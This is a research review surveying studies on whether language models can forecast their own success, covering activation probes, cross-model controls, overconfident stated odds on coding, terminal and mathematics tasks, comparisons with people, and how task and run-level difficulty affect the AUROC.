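There is little other evidence on model size. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) predicted success on trivia for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The largest reasoning models with published results are the 32-billion-parameter ones that Zhang and colleagues tested. All of these are far weaker than the best commercial systems of late 2026. The companies that run those systems have access to the activations and could do the experiment, but as of December 2026 none has published a result. Outsiders can only approximate it. For instance, *LLM Router* (2026) uses an open model's activations to predict whether closed models will succeed, so it has a very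 good representation of the question but no access to the closed models' internal states.

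## Is the signal self-knowledge or recognition of hard questions?

The evidence so far suggests that the signal is mostly recognition of hard questions. In most tests, a second model reading the same question predicts a model's success about as well as the model itself does. There is some evidence that models have a small advantage in predicting their own success on factual questions, but no evidence of one on mathematics.

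A high AUROC fits either explanation. A probe might detect privileged self-knowledge, such as whether the model has retrieved the fact it needs from memory, or it might only detect features of the question, such as its topic, format and how obscure its subject is.

### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how well a model's success can be predicted from the question alone. They had Llama-3-8B answer factual questions, then predicted its successes with a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers summarizing its meaning. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, so it holds few facts, and it had no access to Llama's activations. It still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions.

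A classifier can sometimes predict a model's failures just by recognizing the type of question. In ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts, Llama got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so the subject was often enough to predict whether its answer would be right. Questions with two options are also easy to recognize, and a guess is right half the time. Answer keys can be incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, any other correct field counts as an error, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

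Seo and colleagues then removed some of these shortcuts, either by testing on subjects absent from training or by dropping the two-option questions.

| Questions | Probe on Llama-3-8B | Sentence encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.684 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-option questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
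| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

The probe's score fell every time, by as much as 0.185. Its lead over the encoder grew on ParaRel and HotpotQA but shrank on Explain.

Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's self-awareness. That interpretation is too favorable, because the encoder is about 350 times smaller than Llama and may be worse at interpreting the questions. A bigger model could recognize that a question concerns an obscure actor without any information about Llama. A fair control therefore has to interpret questions as well as the model it is predicting.

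### Predicting one model from another

Cross-model prediction controls for question difficulty. A researcher records which questions model A gets right, then runs the same questions through models A and B and saves their activations. The researcher trains one probe to predict A's success from A's activations and another to predict it from B's. If the probes do equally well, there is no evidence that A's activations contain information specific to A.

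In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but fine-tuned whole models as predictors instead of fitting probes. When the predictor was given the answer it was judging, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did (an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788), presumably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. The "answerless" setting, where the predictor is given only the question, is the one that matters for forecasting.

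| Model being predicted | AUROC, predicting itself | AUROC, predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate run | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Self-prediction beats prediction by another model in three of six comparisons. The paper puts more weight on accuracy, where Llama3-70B scored 77.6% at predicting itself and Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.2% at predicting Llama. These figures show very little, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right and a predictor that always forecast success would have done just as well.

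The AUROCs are more informative, especially after correcting for some models being better predictors in general. To make this correction, we average the AUROCs of the two self-predictions in each pair and subtract the average for the two cross-predictions. The resulting own-model advantages are 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005 for the three pairs. The two runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself differ by 0.011, so advantages this small could be noise.

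Xiao and colleagues also trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models. Given only the question, it was about two percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on a single model's results. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so other models' results help predict whether a given model will fail.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that the same overlap could hide self-knowledge. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose Gemma's activations show whether Gemma can recall a fact. Llama can usually recall the same facts, so this private information about Gemma also predicts Llama's success. A probe on Gemma could then predict Llama's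 success as well as a probe on Llama does, even if both models had private information about themselves.

To avoid this problem, Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions but also scored them on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUROC from a model's own activations minus the best AUROC from any other model's, averaged over layers. It includes Qwen-3-32B, a larger model added as a check.

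| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts), all | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Mintaka, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA (facts), all | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| TriviaQA, disagreements | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| HotpotQA (facts), all | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
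| HotpotQA, disagreements | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| MATH, disagreements | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

On the full question sets, only Gemma's own activations predicted its results clearly better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations were also usually the best at predicting the other small models' results, probably because they describe the question better. On questions where two models disagreed, a model's own activations were the better predictor in almost every comparison on facts, but in none on MATH. They were the worse predictor on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those.

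Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. The raw gain for the three smaller models is only 0.015 to 0.034. Dividing the raw gain by that share gives the remaining distance, which implies that probes on a model's own activations score roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, or 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. So there may be a private signal, but it is barely better than guessing, even on the questions chosen to reveal it.

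### Why facts might differ from mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues propose memory retrieval as the explanation. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on what it retained from training, which another model can't determine from the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any capable reader can see.

Results by layer give this some support. On factual questions, the advantage of a model's own activations is near zero in the early layers, which mostly encode the surface of the text. It becomes reliable around layers 10 to 15, between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and tends to grow after that. This is roughly what we would expect if the model gradually retrieves a fact as it processes the question. On MATH, the advantage stays near zero at every layer.

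Ashuach and colleagues also ran only the names and nouns from each question through the model. Probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, but none of it on GSM1K. Much of the factual signal therefore seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. Nearly every model is familiar with a famous person, which would explain why so little of the signal is private. The researchers did not alter the signal to see whether the answers changed, so these results do not establish causation.

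The disagreement test is also biased in favor of Llama's activations. On these questions, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so a probe that learned to predict Llama's success from information in Gemma's activations about Gemma's own success will do badly. Llama's activations could therefore predict Llama's success better than Gemma's do without containing any private information about Llama.

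Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that the questions models disagree on are simply harder. They reply that harder questions should hurt both probes equally, whereas the probes on other models' activations lost more. But choosing questions by disagreement would cause that extra loss anyway. The result is decent evidence that some of these models have private information, but it doesn't reliably show how useful that information is. Nobody knows in advance which questions two models will disagree on, and over all questions, most of the advantage of probing a model's own activations disappears.

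### Certainty is not correctness

If there is a private signal, it may concern how settled the model's answer is. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They compared the forecasts with accuracy, defined as the probability the model gives the correct option, and with what they call output consistency:

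consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

On medical topics absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The correlations were 0.84 and 0.99, respectively, on arithmetic problems much like its training problems. Across models and datasets, forecasts followed consistency more closely the further the questions were from the training questions.

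Yax and colleagues conclude that, on questions similar to the training questions, a model has learned its own record of right and wrong answers, much as an outside observer could. On other questions, they conclude that its forecast reflects how concentrated its own answer distribution is, which they call first-person metacognition. They didn't check whether another model's activations would predict this equally well, so the first-person label is still a hypothesis.

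The distinction matters when a model is confident in a wrong answer. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts never fell below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. It scored lower than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) found a similar problem with answers a model had already given. Probes meant to detect correctness often scored wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected.

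### Testing what models do

Another way to look for self-knowledge is to set tasks where using it helps. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with two games for commercial and open models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose past results are in the prompt. To maximize the team's score, the model should pass on questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had earlier answered the same questions correctly, controlling for visible cues such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3. When he used the model's earlier uncertainty instead of its correctness, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which fits the idea that any internal signal tracks certainty.

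Visible cues often influenced the choices at least as much, and the models didn't always use them well. Several passed on more questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

Ackerman found no difference between factual and reasoning questions, which seems to conflict with the results of Ashuach and colleagues. But the two studies use different controls. Ackerman controlled for visible cues but not for difficulty that a second model could recognize, so his correlations may substantially reflect an ordinary ability to recognize hard questions.

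The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The prompt repeats a question the model has already answered, says that the answer was wrong without showing it, and asks for a different one. A model that could work out what it had said would avoid saying it again. As a baseline, Ackerman used a prompt saying that the earlier response had been lost. Relative to this baseline, the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that he couldn't explain by random choice, deliberately implausible answers or added noise. Models that did well in one game didn't reliably do well in the other. Ackerman compares this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person knows that they know the word but can't say it.

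Researchers have also applied the cross-model test to behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own output, such as the second character. Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same facts about Llama, though the approach failed on longer outputs such as stories. Song and colleagues replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage in self-prediction after accounting for similarity, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

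Newer results mostly go against the idea that models have an advantage in predicting their own behavior. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behavior as well as their own. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also found no consistent advantage, apart from one pairing of Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that a misleading sentence wouldn't change their answers to a school mathematics problem, but it did in at least nine of ten trials.

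Even a written record of a model's past behavior doesn't seem to help the model predict itself more than it helps an outsider. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read their own measured history predicted their behavior with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted those models' behavior from the same histories.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the main recent evidence for self-knowledge. It found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior on other questions more than an explanation from a different family of models that had given the same answer. But the model writes that explanation after it answers, so the result provides little evidence on whether models can forecast failure before attempting a task.

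### What follows for using the forecasts

A forecast can be useful without being introspective. A company that wants to predict whether a commercial model will solve a mathematics problem may lose little accuracy by fitting a probe to an open model's activations, though it would still need a record of which problems the commercial model has solved. In the tests by Ashuach and colleagues, other models' activations predicted success in mathematics as well as the model's own did, though the largest model they tried had 32 billion parameters. For facts, switching to the best outside model lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02 over a full set of questions.

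The missing self-knowledge matters more when a company is choosing between two models, because the choice affects the result only if one model would succeed and the other would fail. In those cases, even a model's own activations did little better than chance on factual questions.

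## What odds do models give when asked before they start?

Models usually give odds that are too high. On programming, command-line and research mathematics tasks, their average forecasts have been between 13 and 77 percentage points above their actual success rates. They still tend to give somewhat higher odds to tasks they go on to complete, so the forecasts carry a little information. The forecasts' AUROC is mostly between 0.5, which is chance, and 0.75.

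### How researchers ask

The simplest method is to give the model the task in a single prompt and ask for a number. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) told each model not to solve the problem, warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences, and asked for only a percentage. They wanted careful estimates, but they didn't tell the models to avoid overconfidence.

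Other studies ask for confidence in different ways. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for a number between 0 and 1 five times per task and averaged the replies, which reduces sampling noise. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways they might fail before giving a percentage. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a scale of phrases much like the one Yang and colleagues used, but asks only after the model has answered. For agents, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) attaches a number from 0 to 100 to every action. The number is meant to reflect the chance that the whole run succeeds, because several different next steps may be equally correct.

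A model's measured overconfidence depends on the wording and order of the questions. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o were less overconfident when a first prompt asked only for confidence and a separate prompt asked for the answer. Telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy.

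Reasoning models are the most likely to start solving the task before giving their odds, because they may write thousands of hidden tokens first and finish the whole task in them. The model is then judging an answer it has already finished, and producing the percentage takes about as much compute as an attempt.

Barkan and colleagues dealt with this by setting the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may spend on hidden reasoning, to zero for short tasks. This produces a real forecast, but for a weaker version of the model than most people use. Researchers can leave reasoning on for long agent tasks, such as fixing a large program, because a model can't complete them by thinking alone. It has to run commands and read the results.

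### Short programming tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The newest models were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which problems they were more likely to solve.

The researchers also checked whether more capable models forecast better, ranking the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Llama and GPT models, neither overconfidence nor AUROC improved with capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and AUROC appeared to rise, but most still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

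Falling overconfidence alone is weak evidence of better self-assessment, because a model that always forecasts a 90% chance of success becomes less overconfident whenever it gets better at the tasks. The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence because a constant forecast can't produce it, but a few models from one company are too few to show a clear trend.

### Do the odds improve once work begins?

We might expect an agent's estimates to improve as it works, since it learns more about the task. For software, this mostly doesn't happen.

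Barkan and colleagues tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues in open-source software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command, and after every call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. The earliest estimates came after one tool call, so they are not quite forecasts made before starting. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success at the task.

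All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call for only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 with reasoning off). The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which gradually closed the gap between the two. Models with reasoning on did no better than the others.

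Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts before the models started work. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which a typical fix changes 107 lines across four files. The brackets in the table show 95% intervals, which the paper gives for two of the models.

| Model | Success rate | Average forecast before | AUROC before | Average estimate after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
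| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than later estimates did, even though the forecaster had less information. None of the differences is statistically significant, and if the two kinds of estimate were equally good, all three differences would still favor the same kind at least a quarter of the time. The intervals are also wide enough that the forecasts made before the work might be no better than guessing.

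All three models' forecasts were less accurate than saying 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. GPT scored 0.33, Gemini 0.77 and Claude 0.34, where lower is better. Asking several models didn't help either. If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models agreed on 87% of tasks but were right on only 13% of those.

Kaddour and colleagues also had a monitoring agent read the unfinished work at three points. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell almost equally on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, so the decline doesn't seem to reflect growing awareness of failure.

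These falling estimates seem to conflict with the Sonnet models' rising confidence in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Barkan's models assessed work they were still doing, while Kaddour's monitors read another agent's unfinished work and had instructions to look for signs of confusion. Neither study tested this explanation.

Telling models to look for bugs when reviewing finished patches made GPT less confident but no better at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones. It may have helped the other two models. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, though neither gain was significant. Claude's 0.64 only matched its AUROC from before any patch was written, and the bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

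On short questions, models usually estimate their odds of being right better after answering than before. Kale asked two commercial models for those odds before and after they answered questions from nine public datasets.

| Model | Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
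| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The exception is Claude on mathematics, where its forecasts were no better than guessing and its later estimates were fairly good. Kale also reports large calibration errors, but these are hard to interpret. Unlike AUROC, they are distorted by how he chose the questions, which kept both right and wrong answers to at most 65% of a set. If a model normally gets 95% of school problems right, discarding many of its successes will make it look overconfident.

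Web research resembles the short questions in this respect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Step Matters* that the confidence five open models stated at the end of long searches had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with at most 0.60 halfway through. This may be because a model can check a short answer against the evidence it has just read, while a code patch can look right and still break something that only a test would reveal.

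Kale also compared stated forecasts with probes on the same five open models, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Before the models answered, the best probe's AUROC was higher than the stated forecasts' by 0.11 on facts, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. The models' activations therefore contain information about success that their stated odds leave out. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which were trained on about a thousand graded examples of the same kind of questions, while the stated forecasts used no such examples.

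### Results from late 2026

Two recent studies found the same overconfidence in newer models. In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues published forecasts for command-line tasks such as configuring servers and repairing code. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on this kind of task. They ran up to 32 attempts per task to get good estimates of the true success rates. Each average forecast below is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

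| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, by nearly as much as their success rates fell. But the forecasts barely reflect how good each model is. On TBLite, success rates differ by 31 points between the best and worst model, and forecasts by only 9. Extra training raised Tmax's success rate 13 points above that of the model it was trained from, but its forecasts were slightly lower. On one task about website logins, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded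 in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21. Forecasting 73%, its overall success rate, for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.20.

The most demanding test so far used unsolved math problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give its odds for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty.

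| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each of the 87 problems, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved 9 (10.3%), with proofs checked by computer. That is impressive for research mathematics but far below its forecast. Its Brier score was 0.351, again worse than forecasting 50% every time.

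The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with odds of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would therefore do well to try the problems with the highest odds first. But a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for this AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and that interval is probably too narrow because it treats the problems as unrelated, while five of the nine successes belonged to two groups of linked problems.

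The 51-point gap was measured on problems the model recommended, and this selection probably made the overconfidence worse. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would stay calibrated on the problems it rated above 50%, but one that makes random errors will pick many problems whose odds it overestimated. The gap might be smaller on problems that somebody else chose.

### Are people any better?

People are overconfident too, though how they compare with models depends on the task and the model. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same three games: identifying rough sketches, answering trivia, and answering questions about an unnamed university. After a short practice round with feedback, each player predicted its total score, then played the game and estimated the score it had achieved. The table gives averages.

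| Game | Player | Forecast | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
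| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| 30 university questions | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| 30 university questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| 30 university questions | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| 30 university questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

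Claude Sonnet was slightly underconfident in both question games, so overconfidence isn't universal. People's good calibration on trivia means less than it seems to, because each question had only two options and they scored about what guessing would give. They were also well calibrated only on average, because individual errors partly cancelled out. The typical person's trivia forecast missed by 3.5 questions, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT and 2.2 for Claude Sonnet.

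After the sketches, people adjusted their expectations sensibly, while Gemini became even more confident after getting almost everything wrong. But after the trivia game, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores, and people's average estimate moved further away. These results are more mixed than those in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, which reports that only the people adjusted their expectations after playing. The study also used free chatbots from 2024 and early 2025. And because the forecasts were for total scores, they don't show whether people are better at predicting which questions they will miss.

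A forecast for a whole type of task is even less reliable. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 31 tables of data, with tasks such as predicting from survey answers whether a person has diabetes. They described each task and asked the model to rate its skill before it saw any rows. The ratings had some relation to performance for GPT-4o but none for the three smaller models.

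A better guide to performance was to run the model on rows without known answers and measure how much its predictions varied. For GPT-4o, this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance across tables. Models that gave nearly the same prediction for every row tended to do badly. Performance also varied a great deal within a single table. For GPT-4o-mini, the choice of table accounted for only 19% of the variation, so even a good estimate of its knowledge of each subject would not have helped it much in predicting how it would do on a particular task.

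### Why are the odds too high?

The best-supported explanation is that models' stated confidence changes too little with task difficulty. Suppose a model's forecast is always 40% plus half its true chance of success. It will forecast 50% for a task it completes 20% of the time, 80% for one it completes 80% of the time, and 90% for one it always completes. It is therefore badly overconfident on hard tasks and slightly underconfident on easy ones.

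In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The researchers also varied difficulty directly by asking models to guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. In the hardest version, the models stated 34% confidence but had only about a 10% chance of being right. As the task got easier, they became underconfident. The models stated their confidence along with their answers, but the same pattern could apply to forecasts made before an attempt.

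That can't be the full explanation, though. In the results from Suvarna and colleagues, forecasts fell almost as much as success rates did on the harder benchmark, and GLM-5.2 was overconfident even on tasks it usually completed. The forecasts erred mainly by not reflecting how much the models differed in ability. This fits the evidence that models are better at identifying hard questions than at identifying their own limits.

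Models might be overconfident partly because they normally have no record of their own results. Barkan and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment by telling models about their earlier failures. Some models then gave lower odds of success, but all of them remained overconfident.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models are overconfident because they favor their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favoritism isn't the main cause. Favoritism also couldn't explain high odds given before any patch exists.

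Other explanations are conjectures. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer more confident, which might explain why reviews were no better than forecasts. They also suggest that Gemini averaged 99% because it tends not to express uncertainty. Khaitan and colleagues describe cases in which ChatGPT mistook a promising route for a nearly complete proof. The problem it rated at 90%, for instance, depended on a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove. Training that rewards confident-sounding answers could also raise the odds models give, but none of these studies compared the same model before and after such training.

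## In long agent tasks, what can be known before the first step?

Before an agent starts, a forecaster can estimate how often it succeeds at a task, but not whether the next attempt will succeed. Knowing the success rate still helps a lot, because coding agents fix some bugs nearly every time and others almost never. But forecasters that read only the task description estimate this rate fairly poorly. Watching the first few steps of a run adds little, at least with strong models.

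A model's state before it generates anything is the same on every attempt at a task, so a forecast based on that state can't predict how the attempts will differ. In a long task they can diverge widely, because opening a different file at the first step changes what the model reads afterwards.

### Two Django bugs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit with two bugs in Django, a Python web framework. The same agent attempted each bug ten times, fixing the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A forecaster could match these rates by giving every attempt at the easy bug a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard bug a 10% chance.

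The 20 attempts contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 success-failure pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the success was on the easy bug and the failure on the hard one. The forecaster ranks these correctly.
- In one pair it was the other way round, and the forecaster gets it wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts were at the same bug. They have the same forecast, so each pair counts as half right.

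That gives 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100, or an AUROC of 0.90. For either bug alone, the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. The forecaster is therefore very useful for choosing which bug to give the agent, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to stop an attempt that has already begun.

### Splitting the AUROC

The same arithmetic works for any number of tasks. Let w be the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts were at the same task. Then

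pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (cross-task AUROC)

In the Django example, w is 0.18. With more tasks, the number of cross-task pairs grows much faster than the number of same-task pairs, so w shrinks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a w of 0.00068 for one model's runs on 500 tasks with ten attempts each. With that w, if two monitors ranked the tasks equally well, but one perfectly predicted which attempts at each task would fail and the other guessed, the first monitor's pooled AUROC would be only 0.0003 higher.

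In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) derives the same formula for mathematics problems. Bulut points out that with one attempt per problem, w is zero, so a pooled AUROC can't show whether a predictor has any run-level signal.

A forecast made before the first step is the same for every attempt at a task, so its within-task AUROC is always 0.5 and it can only rank tasks. The formula matters instead for monitors that watch a run and are claimed to detect when it is going wrong.

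### What repeated attempts show

In a study published in October 2026, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the two parts separately, using public recordings in which the same agent attempted the same task several times.

| Recordings | Models | Tasks | Runs | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software) | Three Llama 3 models, 8B to 405B | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench (software) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 28% |
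| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (software) | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 41% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (software) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 35% |

The last column is the share of model-task pairs with at least one success and one failure. In the other 59% to 78%, the model either always succeeded or always failed. More attempts would produce more mixed outcomes, but the outcome clearly depends a great deal on the task.

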